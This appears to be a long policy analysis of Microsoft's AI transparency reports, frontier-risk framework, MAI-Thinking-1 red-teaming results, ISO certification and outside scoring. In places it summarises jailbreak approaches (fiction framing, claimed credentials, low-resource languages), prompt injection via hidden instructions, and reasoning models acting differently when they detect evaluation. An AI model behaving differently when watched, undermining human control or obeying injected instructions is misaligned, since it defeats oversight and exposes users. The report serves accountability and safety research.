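In May 2024, shortly after the first transparency report came out, Microsoft and 15 other AI developers agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. As a result, Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025. The current version, *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026), covers five capabilities.

| Tracked capability | What the model could do | Added | Risk levels defined |
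|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Give significant help to someone trying to develop and use one | 2025 | Yes |
| Offensive cyberoperations | Give significant help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks | 2025 | Yes |
| Advanced autonomy | Complete expert-level tasks by itself, including AI research | 2025 | Yes |
| Loss of control | Undermine control until people can't reliably direct, change or stop it | 2026 | No |
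| Harmful manipulation | Strategically distort people's behaviour or beliefs at scale | 2026 | No |

Microsoft applies the framework in five steps:

1. *Screening.* Microsoft tests the model on general skills such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. It does this at four points between early training and release, and at least every six months. The tests must be hard enough that the best models typically score below 70 percent.
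2. *Deeper assessment.* If the model shows frontier capabilities, testers look for the tracked ones. They try to bring out everything it can do, for example by giving it extra training or connecting it to tools.
3. *Rating.* For each tracked capability, Microsoft rates the model's risk before safeguards as low, medium, high or critical.
4. *Safeguards.* A model rated low or medium can go ahead under the company's ordinary rules. One rated high or critical needs further review and protection, and Microsoft tests it again to confirm that the risk has fallen to medium or below.
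5. *Decision.* Senior executives or their delegates decide whether to release it. If Microsoft can't reduce a risk enough, it will pause development and deployment.

The ratings describe levels of ability in words. For autonomy, a model is rated low if it can do only a few basic tasks, such as programming jobs that take a person less than an hour. It is medium if it can do jobs that take a few hours, high if it can do several days' worth of general work, and critical if it can fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the labour cost. The weapons levels depend on who gets the help. A model is medium if it gives an expert some assistance with a known weapon, and high if it gives meaningful assistance to someone with only a general science education.

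Most ordinary crime falls below the risk threshold for stricter release rules. For example, a model that helps an unskilled person plan a simple phishing attack, but does not carry it out, is a medium risk, so Microsoft can release it under its ordinary rules. The Responsible AI Standard covers everyday harms of this kind.

The framework has no levels for loss of control or harmful manipulation. Microsoft is still researching how to test for them before release and how much risk to accept. It therefore has no published basis for rating a model on either, although the framework calls for a rating on every tracked capability.

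The framework also contains promises about disclosure:

- Microsoft will publish information about a model's capabilities and limitations, the relevant evaluations, and its risk classification. It will take care to limit dangerous details and protect commercially sensitive information.
- It will report on tracked capabilities as regulation requires and "as appropriate".
- It will disclose, "where applicable", how far and in what way qualified outsiders took part in evaluations.
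- It will publish any material revision of the framework within 30 days of adopting it.

The promised risk classification matters most to readers because it is a result. The promise doesn't specify where Microsoft will publish it, so either a model card or a transparency report would satisfy it. It also doesn't specify what Microsoft must disclose about a model that gets no rating because it did not go beyond screening.

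Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) committed the company to revisiting its list of tracked capabilities frequently, and the first annual revision added two. Under the revised framework, Microsoft screens any model subject to frontier requirements in laws such as the EU AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. It also screens any model, including another company's, that it trains further using more than a third of the computing power of the original training.

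### Frontier risk in each report

The 2024 report predates the framework. On frontier risk, it mainly described a plan for outsiders to test highly capable models for biological and cyber risks. The 2025 report added a short description of the framework, which was then four months old.

The 2026 report contains more on frontier risk, spread over several chapters. Microsoft added tests to an internal platform for "capabilities for biology research", hazardous content and "non-compliant behaviors". It did not disclose the names of the tests, the models tested or the scores. It also gave more attention to measuring offensive cyber capabilities. Through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, it supported grants for laboratory experiments on biological risk scenarios and safeguards.

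Researchers found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, behave differently when they detect that someone is evaluating them. Microsoft reported that the models were more likely to comply with harmful requests that seemed hypothetical or free of consequences. An obviously artificial test could therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is in normal use, though a real attacker can also call a request hypothetical. The finding applies to reasoning models in general, and Microsoft did not connect it to the release of any product.

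Microsoft also uses "frontier" for features that are simply new, which can mislead readers. In 2025 it launched an Emerging Technologies programme to examine "frontier AI capabilities", and its examples are memory and agents that operate a computer. These bring their own risks, but they are not among the framework's five tracked capabilities.

Readers learn that Microsoft has a system for rating risk, but the three reports' chapters on how it builds and releases AI don't give any model's risk level under the framework or the result of any dangerous-capability test.

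The 2026 report also gives two accounts of the framework's revision that are hard to reconcile. In the chapter on trends, Microsoft wrote that it had updated the framework "to address loss of control risks". Eleven pages later, it wrote that the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy" and that the update clarified how it tracks loss of control and harmful manipulation. The framework's change log lists both topics as additions.

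Both accounts could be true if Microsoft was already watching for loss of control and only wrote it down in 2026, or if the addition has had no practical effect so far. The missing thresholds make the second explanation more likely. But Microsoft also changed the range of models it screens and how often it repeats deeper assessments, and these look like operational changes unless it had already been working that way. According to the framework, Microsoft tracks loss of control and is still developing a test for it, but a customer who read only the chapter on trends might conclude that Microsoft already has a working test.

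### MAI-Thinking-1

MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose reasoning model that Microsoft built from scratch, is the product in the 2026 report that should most clearly come with frontier-risk results. The report devotes five sentences to it, in a box beside the case study of the MAI-Image models, which runs over three pages. Microsoft wrote that the team had identified a broader range of risks than for the image models, including harmful content, agentic risks and cyber misuse. Microsoft released the model to selected customers first, tested it more broadly, and opened a public preview in August 2026. The entry describes no test results or safeguards.

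Most of what the public knows about the model's safety comes from *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report by Microsoft AI, the division that built the model. Over fifteen rounds of internal red teaming, safety researchers and hired testers tried more than 2,170 scenarios in 25 categories of forbidden content. Each scenario was a conversation of five to ten turns, so testers could keep pushing after a first refusal. Some approaches, such as presenting a request as fiction or claiming professional credentials, kept working for different testers.

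Microsoft AI also ran about 9,500 jailbreak prompts, grouped by how much effort the attacker makes. It published these success rates, where lower is safer:

| Type of attack | MAI-Thinking-1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simple change to the request | 4.4% | 7.0% | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| Several changes combined | 17.6% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 15.0% |
| Attacks that adapt to the model's answers | 26.8% | 32.3% | 25.1% | 26.4% |

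MAI-Thinking-1 performed about as well as its rivals, though it may have been at a disadvantage because the other models' results include their companies' own safety filters. More than a quarter of the adaptive attacks still succeeded. These results are much more informative than the five sentences in the transparency report.

The AI Red Team and outside firms also tested the model and found that it gave answers in Yoruba, Telugu, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Malay that it reliably refused to give in English. Microsoft AI added training data in the affected languages and closed "a significant portion" of the gap. Other improvements appear as percentages without a starting point. Between the first tests and the final version, the success rate fell by about 44 percent for jailbreaks, 30 percent for child safety attacks and 20 percent for mental health attacks. As with the 75 percent reduction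 for Phi-3, a reader can't tell how many attacks still work.

In its account of the independent testing, Microsoft AI wrote that structured evaluations of dangerous capabilities were "out of scope for this release". Such evaluations would show whether a model gives real help to someone making a weapon. Microsoft may have meant only that the independent testers didn't do them, and may have done them elsewhere, or it may have meant that nobody did them before the June release.

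The published safety results can't replace them. MAI-Thinking-1 did better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a comparison that included weapons-related requests, but the comparison measured whether each model refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. Two models could each refuse 95 of 100 questions about making a toxin, with one giving textbook facts in its other five answers and the other solving a problem that a skilled chemist had been stuck on. The second model would be far more dangerous despite having the same refusal rate. The difference matters because determined attackers can get past refusals, as the results for adaptive attacks show.

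The transparency report lists "agentic risks" among those in focus for MAI-Thinking-1, but the internal red teamers did not test the model's use of tools. The model's page in the Foundry catalogue, Microsoft's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), warns that Microsoft has not evaluated it for fully autonomous agents that act on untrusted material without human oversight or other controls. That warning is useful to developers and should also appear in the transparency report's entry on the model.

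The other release documents add little about risk:

- Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* has six fields, including the acceptable use policy, in which the provider "has not supplied this information". For safety, it refers readers to the technical report. A fuller card may exist, since the catalogue page cites a numbered section on languages that this one lacks.
- Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026), the launch post, explains that training penalised both unsafe answers and needless refusals. It contains no risk rating.
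- Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) is about training data. It dates the release to 2 June 2026 but mentions data collected as late as July, so the August version may have had more training than the one in the technical report.

One possible reason for the missing rating is that the model fell just outside the framework. The EU AI Act's extra duties for the most powerful models normally begin when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's threshold is ten times higher. A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) in use at any moment and by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in training. Microsoft AI reported 34.7 billion active parameters and 33.55 trillion tokens before the final stage of training:

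6 × 34.7 billion × 33.55 trillion ≈ 7.0 × 10²⁴

That is about 70 percent of the EU threshold. The final training stage, in which the model practised on tasks and received scores, would have had to add another 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to cross it. It may have done so, because these runs lasted thousands of steps. The estimate is too rough to settle this, but it shows that Microsoft could have released its main reasoning model without having to screen it under the framework, in which case there would be no risk classification to publish. Neither the safety sections of the technical report nor the transparency report's entry indicates whether Microsoft screened the model.

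### Everyday harms

The everyday harms that Microsoft's reports discuss have changed with events. In the 2024 report, NewsGuard's test of Designer drew attention to false stories about elections. None of the five trends that open the 2026 report is about elections. When Microsoft discusses deception there, it focuses mainly on fraud, including impersonation and deepfakes (fake recordings or images of real people).

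As part of its response, Microsoft labels the content its products generate, combining watermarks with a verifiable record of the content's origin stored in the file. A screenshot would lose the record but might keep the watermark, so the two methods complement each other. The company described growing "readiness" to apply them across its products but did not give the share of generated images that carry either one.

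Microsoft also acted against fraud outside its own products. In 2025, its Digital Crimes Unit worked with international law enforcement to dismantle a network that used AI in technical support scams against older adults. Microsoft also sent fraud-prevention messages through the American Association of Retired Persons (AARP) and an affiliated charity. These efforts may well have protected people, but they don't show how often criminals use Microsoft's own AI.

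Microsoft addresses two kinds of risk to children. The first is that people will use image generators to create abusive or sexualised pictures of children, which the MAI-Image team worked to prevent. The second arises when children themselves talk to AI systems. To protect these users, Microsoft described age-based access, stronger protections for adolescents and parental controls through Microsoft Family Safety. It also held workshops in which teenagers helped write guidance on AI companions for other teenagers.

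Microsoft gave more figures about health, though most of them describe demand. Its consumer products, including Bing and Copilot, receive over 50 million health questions a day. Nearly one in five health conversations with Copilot involves someone assessing their own symptoms. For more than 500 common conditions and treatments, Copilot Health shows answers written by Harvard Health, and it ranks other sources using a method from the National Academy of Medicine. These are concrete precautions against unreliable sources. The scale also explains why small error rates matter: if 0.1 percent of 50 million answers were harmful, that would be 50,000 a day. (The rate is invented, because Microsoft published none.)

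The new Sensitive Interactions Policy addresses a slower kind of harm, emotional attachment to AI that remembers a user across sessions. It requires teams to prevent such systems from behaving too much like a person, set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement, and give young people extra protection. If someone talks to a chatbot about their loneliness every night, the chatbot would presumably break the policy by claiming to have missed them, but might not by remembering their sister's name. In its summary, Microsoft doesn't explain where the line is or give test results on how often its products cross it.

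The policy also covers harms similar to those in the framework's new category of harmful manipulation. A chatbot that encourages one user to depend on it causes an everyday harm, but it could meet the framework's definition if it systematically changed the beliefs of millions of users. Microsoft has not published a threshold that separates the two, so outsiders can't tell when a problem would move from the product team to the executives who decide on frontier models.

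### What the case studies are about

A tally of all 20 case studies, including the four online, shows how much more space everyday harms get than frontier risks. Each case study counts once, under the harm that dominates its description of tests and safeguards or, if none clearly dominates, under the most obvious way the product could fail. A case study counts as frontier only if its main risk is one of the five tracked capabilities.

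| Main risk | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 and online | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or faulty output, including health advice and code | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Misuse or exposure of private data | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Deceptive images or voices | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Agents that take unwanted actions | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Harmful or abusive content | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Frontier risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **5** | **4** | **11** | **20** |

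Several accounts could fit in more than one of the everyday rows. The two about memory are listed under private data, but an attacker could also plant false memories that produce wrong answers. Copilot for Security deals with cyberattacks, but it is a tool for defenders, so its most obvious failure is a mistaken analysis.

Only the three accounts of agents could reasonably be counted in the frontier row. Microsoft itself wrote that agentic capabilities can increase the risk of losing effective control. But in the account of Copilot Cowork, the main danger is that an outsider tricks the agent with hidden instructions, whereas the framework's definition requires the model itself to undermine human control, for instance by deceiving people. Even with all three in the frontier row, everyday harms would still outnumber frontier risks 17 to 3.

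MAI-Thinking-1 is not in the tally because its entry does not describe a review. Including it would add one model with mixed risks and no results.

The tally measures what Microsoft chose to illustrate, which may differ from where it spends its money and effort. The emphasis on everyday harms isn't unreasonable in itself, because a wrong medical summary can hurt a patient today, and most Microsoft customers need to know about errors and data leaks more than about weapons. The weakness is that the reports include no worked example of the framework, so readers can't see how a frontier review proceeds, even one that ends well.

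### Possible explanations

Much of the imbalance is because Microsoft mostly sells products, many of which rely on other companies' models. Only three of the 20 accounts are about models (Phi, MAI-Image and Fara-7B), and OpenAI is better placed than Microsoft to publish capability results for OpenAI's models. Microsoft's systems still depend on those models for difficult work. For example, Microsoft's code-scanning system passes its hardest cases to GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft launches its own cybersecurity model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash*.

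Microsoft AI acknowledged that MAI-Thinking-1 "does not lead the field". It scored 46 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of computer tasks, against 75.1 percent for GPT-5.4. A model that is behind its rivals is less likely to create a new danger, so its risk rating would probably be low or medium, and easy to publish. The model's weaker performance therefore doesn't explain why Microsoft has published no rating for a model it built and sells.

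Frontier results may belong in documents about individual models, where customers look for them. Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), the card for the small security model that The Decoder described, gives this explanation some support. It reports a score of 0.314 on a test of exploiting flaws in web applications and zero on all three parts of a test of writing exploits. The AI Red Team also tested the model's ability to produce malware, find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and carry out long tasks, and an independent assessor reported no critical findings.

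Even here, a reader can't work out the rating. The scores come from the release version, which had already had safety training, so a zero could mean that the model refused to write exploits or couldn't. Under the framework, testers should overcome this problem by drawing out a model's full abilities. Microsoft published neither a risk level nor the scores from the AI Red Team's own tests. For MAI-Thinking-1, the transparency report links to the launch post, which has no frontier results either. Model documents therefore contain only some of the missing evidence about cyber risk.

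Publishing details can help people cause harm, and Microsoft's framework takes this into account. The concern is strongest in biology, where an answer that got past a safeguard could itself be dangerous to publish. A high rating might also attract people who want to misuse or steal the model. These are good reasons to withhold test questions and answers.

They are weaker reasons to withhold a rating of low or medium. Microsoft has already published success rates for jailbreaks, scores for cyberattack skills and the names of six languages in which attackers got past MAI-Thinking-1's refusals. An attacker could learn more from that list of languages than from a rating of medium. If the model was too small for the framework to apply, Microsoft could say so without helping attackers.

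## Certification and independent scoring

Independent auditors have certified several of Microsoft's AI products under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, and academic researchers have scored the company on its White House commitments. Both are outside checks, but neither tests the figures in the transparency reports.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles, procedures and records an organisation uses to control its work on AI. Microsoft lists risk management, bias, transparency, human oversight and accountability among the standard's subjects. An organisation must assess the risks of its AI, decide who is responsible for them, audit itself and correct the problems it finds.

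A company hires a separate certification body, because the two international bodies that wrote the standard don't certify anyone. The certification body's auditors read documents, interview staff and check samples of records. If the company's practice departs from the standard or from its own procedures, the auditors record a "non-conformity". A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller "surveillance" audit in each year between full audits.

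Suppose a company's rules require a prompt injection test before every release. An auditor might pick ten releases and ask for the test records. If two are missing, the auditor records a non-conformity. If all ten are there, the company passes this part of the audit, even if the tests were easy. It could also pass if many attacks succeeded, as long as managers followed the company's rules for accepting the risk.

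### The certified products

Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat received ISO/IEC 42001:2023 certification in March 2025, according to Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025). In July, Microsoft added Security Copilot and the models in its Azure AI Foundry service to its certified products. An independent auditor reviewed Copilot again in 2026 and recorded no non-conformities and no suggestions for improvement, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*.

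Help Net Security called the 2026 check a recertification, while Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* also called it a surveillance audit. "Surveillance audit" fits the usual three-year cycle better, and such an audit normally examines only part of the management system.

By then Microsoft had eight certified products, according to the Polish technology site CentrumXP: Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot, Copilot Studio, Dragon Copilot (an assistant for clinicians), its version for radiologists, Copilot Health, Foundry and Security Copilot. The total is nine if Copilot Chat is counted separately. MAI-Thinking-1 isn't on the list, though developers can get it through Foundry.

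### What a certificate can't show

Auditors certified how Microsoft manages the models Copilot uses, not the models themselves. CentrumXP reported that Copilot relied mainly on one family of OpenAI models in 2025. A year later, the same management system covered models from several families, so Copilot kept its certificate.

Certification doesn't prove that a product is secure either. Copilot received its first certificate in March 2025, before Microsoft had finished fixing EchoLeak, a critical flaw that let an attacker steal company data with a single email. The auditors' decision could still have been correct, because they were checking whether Microsoft had a suitable process for managing such risks.

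In its July 2025 announcement, Microsoft wrote that the Foundry models and Security Copilot "are validated by an independent third party", which could be misread as meaning that someone had tested the models. Collab365 was more careful, pointing out that the certification doesn't cover any customer's content, permissions or agents. Despite the certification, Copilot can show salary records to any employee if the company has left those records open to all staff.

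The transparency reports are outside the certification too. On its compliance page for Copilot, Microsoft recommends the annual report as further reading, but it lists Copilot and Copilot Chat as the services in scope. Auditors may well have looked at some release reviews to see whether the process worked, but that would not confirm that Microsoft held nearly 2,500 of them in a year.

### Has anyone audited the transparency reports?

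No outside auditor is publicly known to have checked any of the three reports, though one could have checked the figures privately. When an accounting firm checks a company's report, the company normally prints the firm's statement with it, but the contents page of the 2026 report lists no such statement.

Microsoft supports outside assurance in principle. In its 2026 report, it wrote that it was working with governments, researchers and others on shared approaches to "evaluation, transparency, and assurance". It has also worked with large accounting firms. *How Microsoft 365 Copilot builds customer trust with responsible AI* (Bell, 2025) describes a collaboration with Ernst & Young connected with the ISO certification, and Deloitte & Touche reviews some of the company's environmental data.

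### The environmental data

Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026), like the AI reports, is mostly a narrative about strategy and progress. The company publishes the main figures separately in its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026), and Deloitte's work concerns that fact sheet.

Deloitte reviewed specified figures from the section on greenhouse gases, energy, water, waste, packaging and land for the year to June 2025. It also reviewed one figure on plastic packaging for calendar 2025. In a review, accountants mainly ask questions and look for figures that don't make sense, then state whether they know of any important corrections the figures need. This gives less assurance than a full examination. The review did not cover earlier years, Microsoft's goals, its progress towards them, or a second section with more detailed breakdowns.

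| | Environmental data, 2026 | Responsible AI report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside check | Deloitte's review of specified figures | None published |
| Earlier years | Up to five, beside the latest | Few, and most series have gaps |
| Counting rules | About twelve pages of methods and criteria | No definition of a red-teaming operation or a review case |
| Check on progress towards goals | None | None |

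The same activity can produce different totals under different counting rules. Microsoft reported emissions of 21.1 million metric tons for the year under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used accounting standard, and 20.3 million under its own criteria, which give it credit for measures such as buying certificates for cleaner fuel. Readers can see the rules behind both totals, but not the rules for counting the AI Red Team's 67 and "more than 100" operations.

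The environmental tables also include bad years. Emissions from Microsoft's own operations and purchased energy rose from about 403,000 tons to 2.88 million in one year, by the company's market-based measure, which accounts for its renewable energy purchases. Readers can easily see the increase because both figures are in the same row. The AI reports contain few figures that readers can track from year to year this way.

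An accountant could check the AI counts in much the same way, once Microsoft defined what it was counting. Readers would then know that the number of release reviews was right, though not whether the reviewers were strict. Deloitte's work also excluded goals. Copying that exclusion would leave a serious gap, because readers of the AI reports most want to know whether Microsoft keeps its promises.

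### A score for the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether the 16 companies that had signed the commitments by July 2024 were keeping them. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the original wording. Two researchers separately answered each question for each company, and the whole team settled disagreements. They accepted only information the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, so leaks, news reports and outside tests didn't count.

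Microsoft scored 22 of the 30 points (73.3 percent). It came fourth, behind OpenAI (83.3 percent), Anthropic (80 percent) and Google (76.7 percent). The average score was 16 points (53 percent).

The order at the top is less certain than Microsoft's lead over the average. Only three points separate Microsoft from OpenAI, and the two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of 480 answers, about seven per company, so a few different judgments could have changed the ranking.

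These examples show what the researchers accepted as evidence from Microsoft:

| Question | Microsoft document | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Does it red-team its own models? | Post about its red-teaming software | Point |
| Do outside experts red-team them? | 2024 transparency report | No point: Microsoft was building capacity, but it was unclear whether outsiders had tested its models |
| Does it limit access to the files that contain its models? | Update for a UK summit in 2023 | Point |
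| Does it publish evaluations of severe risks? | Technical report on Phi-4 | No point: no results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks |
| Does it empower its trust and safety team? | Post about its responsible AI programme | No point: Microsoft had a Responsible AI Council, but there was no evidence about the team's powers |

Wang and colleagues cited a transparency report only once in their scoring of Microsoft, to explain why they did not award the point for outside red teaming. The update Microsoft had prepared for the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit supported six of the company's 22 points.

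Timing explains some of this. For questions about a particular model, the researchers looked at each company's flagship, and for Microsoft they chose Phi-4, which the company released in December 2024, seven months after the first transparency report. The second report describes tests of Phi-4, but it came out after the study's cut-off date.

Microsoft could reasonably object to the choice of Phi-4. The version of the commitments it signed in July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and Phi-4 is a small model. Wang and colleagues based their choice partly on the September 2023 version, which covered models more powerful than the signing company's most advanced model.

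The score also doesn't measure the share of promises that Microsoft kept. A company lost a point if it kept a promise without publishing evidence, and some companies gained points for questions that didn't apply to them. Anthropic, for instance, received all four points for watermarking because it made no image or audio models. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour seemed to conflict with them.

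Microsoft might score higher if it were assessed again. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, based on their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Microsoft's 2026 agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation might earn it the same point.

The paper doesn't mention a reply from Microsoft. Microsoft did respond earlier, when Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review contacted the seven original signatories to check the same commitments for their first anniversary. Only Inflection didn't answer. According to Wang and colleagues, Heikkilä found progress on red teaming and watermarking but less evidence of progress on information sharing and public reporting.

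### No score in the transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rates companies on what they disclose about their main AI models. It uses 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 concern how a company built its model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use and effects. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

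Microsoft declined to take part and has no score. The team contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write reports answering the indicators. It also used companies' own published documents to score six that had not submitted reports, including Anthropic and xAI, because of their importance. It didn't do this for Microsoft, so it didn't use Microsoft's transparency reports for this edition.

Wan and colleagues listed the reasons companies gave for declining, but didn't say which company gave which reason. One company said that this type of transparency wasn't appropriate for businesses focused on enterprise customers. That is a weak excuse, because the three highest-scoring companies all focus on enterprise customers, but it may not have been Microsoft's reason.

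The absence of a score does not mean that Microsoft would score poorly. Its annual reports would probably satisfy some indicators, such as whether a company has a body that reviews important issues before release. They would probably fail others, such as whether a company discloses the outside parties it hires to evaluate a model's risks, because in 2026 Microsoft gave only the number of firms and institutes it had used.

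Wan and colleagues sent every scored company its initial results and gave it a week to respond, after which scores rose by an average of almost ten points. A score based only on Microsoft's published documents might therefore have understated what the company was willing to disclose. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani co-wrote both the index and the White House study, so the two are not entirely separate judgments of the industry.

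### Reactions to the reports

News coverage of the transparency reports has mostly summarised them. MSPoweruser credited Microsoft with "deeper governance and global reach" in its headline about the second report. Quartz misreported the origin of the first report and the timing of its 30 tools.

There is little substantive criticism of the reports. The sharpest assessment of a report's contents may be Wang and colleagues' decision not to award the single point for red teaming. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues questioned how the whole industry uses the term "red teaming", and Zack Korman of Pistachio criticised Microsoft's silence about a particular fault in Copilot, but neither critique was a review of a transparency report.

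One likely reason is that the reports give critics little to dispute. Critics can't easily challenge a count of reviews when nobody knows how many products failed. Anthropic's periodic risk reports, in which the company rates the dangers of its own models, have attracted much closer reading. A day after the August 2026 edition appeared, ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) had noted two worsened risk ratings and an eleven-month gap in a safety classifier, which Anthropic had previously missed.

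The blogger thezvi was sceptical of these reports but came to value them because Anthropic revealed alarming information it did not have to disclose (*Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic is also more prominent than Microsoft in AI safety debates, so the difference in attention isn't due only to what the two companies publish.

### How METR reviewed Anthropic's reports

METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, has gone further than these commentators because Anthropic gave it non-public internal information. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR used the internal information to examine this argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim.

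METR then published an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's public report, and said it would publish another if any other changes affected its opinion (METR, 2026). It kept both versions of its review available, with an appendix explaining how it had worked and how the versions differed. Readers can therefore see Anthropic's claim, METR's objection and how METR's view developed. They no longer have to rely on Anthropic's account alone, though they do have to trust METR's judgment of the unpublished material.

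Anthropic wrote in its August report that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR has since published its own study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

Microsoft has published no comparable review of its transparency reports. It also did not take part in an earlier METR exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks of AI agents used inside AI companies. The resulting study, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), states that, except where noted, the companies had not removed anything important to METR's conclusions. A similar statement in a review of Microsoft's reports would let readers know whether the omissions mattered while the company kept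 sensitive details private.

An outside evaluator could learn a lot from a small part of Microsoft's records. Suppose that 5 percent of its nearly 2,500 reviewed releases had gone ahead with a requirement unmet. If the evaluator examined 60 of them at random, the chance of finding no such case would be:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05

If all 60 sampled releases had met their requirements, that would be good evidence of a failure rate below about 5 percent. The evaluator would need the full list of releases, including any that Microsoft would rather not discuss, and would have to choose the sample itself. It could then publish the result without naming any products.

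## Testing specific promises against the public record

Outsiders can't draw samples from Microsoft's internal records, so anyone who wants to know whether the company keeps its promises has to work with what is public. The table below grades eight promises by how far public evidence goes:

- *Reports alone:* the three transparency reports are enough to tell whether Microsoft kept the promise.
- *Another document:* a reader also needs some other public record, such as a model card or an image file.
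- *Not checkable:* no public record would settle the question.

The grades measure the evidence and not Microsoft's conduct, since a company can keep a promise that nobody is able to check.

| Promise | Where Microsoft made it | Key words | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | White House commitments | "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" | Another document |
| Reporting on new models | White House commitments | "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" | Another document |
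| Marking AI content | White House commitments | "mechanisms that enable users to understand if audio or visual content is AI-generated" | Another document |
| Protecting model weights | White House commitments | "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights" | Not checkable |
| Annual report | Microsoft's own 2023 pledges | "release an annual transparency report to inform the public" | Reports alone |
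| Disclosing vulnerabilities | Microsoft's own 2023 pledges | "disclose vulnerabilities related to our AI technologies in accordance with our CVE process" | Another document |
| Sensitive Use reviews | Responsible AI Standard, as described in 2026 | "where foreseeable use or misuse triggers one of the following criteria" | Not checkable |
| Training content | 2025 report | "new information detailing the content used for training GPAI models developed by Microsoft" | Another document |

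The only promise that the reports can settle by themselves is the promise to publish them.

### Red teaming before release

The White House commitment covers internal and external testing for misuse, risks to society, and national security concerns such as biological and cyber threats. A general-purpose reasoning model from 2026, such as MAI-Thinking-1, is almost certainly more powerful than the 2023 models used as the threshold for this commitment.

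Microsoft included a more exact version of the promise in its own list of pledges. Before releasing a "new and highly capable" foundation model that it trained itself, Microsoft will have at least one independent outside expert red-team it. This will "include testing of dangerous capabilities". Microsoft will share summarised results with "key stakeholders", a term that doesn't have to include the public.

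The transparency reports give totals for operations and outside firms but don't match the firms to products, so a reader has to look at documents about individual models. The technical report on MAI-Thinking-1 is the best of these. Outside firms and the AI Red Team found weak refusals in six languages, and Microsoft AI added training data in response, so at least some of the outside testing must have come before the final version. This is good evidence that Microsoft kept the core of the promise for this model.

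Microsoft AI said, however, that structured evaluations of dangerous capabilities were out of scope for the release, which looks like a gap given the 2023 pledge. Microsoft could argue that a model behind its rivals isn't "highly capable", a term in the pledge that it did not define. It could also argue that the outside testers covered dangerous topics in their attacks without running structured evaluations. Readers can't choose between these answers without knowing what the testers did.

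There is less public evidence for the MAI-Image models, and Microsoft didn't mention red teaming by outside experts in its case study of them. For OpenAI's models, Microsoft pledged only to refer customers to the results that OpenAI publishes, so the relevant documents are OpenAI's. The grade of "another document" therefore applies only to some models.

### Reporting on new models

This commitment is easier to test because an outsider can list the models Microsoft has released and look for a model card or technical report for each one.

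The timing of Microsoft's model cards has improved. Microsoft announced its first in-house image generator on 13 October 2025 and began adding it to products on 4 November, according to its *Introducing MAI-Image-1, debuting in the top 10 on LMArena* (2025). The model card linked in the 2026 transparency report has 13 November in its file name, nine days after the model reached users, though an earlier version may have existed. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026), which covers the successor, is dated 18 March 2026, the day before that model's release.

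The content varies more. MAI-Thinking-1 has a long technical report with attack success rates, but also a short model card with six fields that Microsoft did not fill in. Someone who found only the card would conclude that Microsoft had disclosed much less than it did.

The right document can be hard to find. *MAI-Image-2*, the model's page in Microsoft's Foundry catalogue, has a heading for the public data summary, followed by a notice that the provider "has not supplied this information". Microsoft is the provider, and it has published a summary of the training data elsewhere. A customer who relied on the catalogue would wrongly conclude that Microsoft had broken its promise.

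### Marking AI-generated content

Microsoft turned the White House commitment on marking into a promise anyone can test. In 2023, it pledged that Designer and Bing Image Creator would automatically sign their images using C2PA, a public technical standard for recording where a file came from. Microsoft expected to finish the engineering by the end of that year.

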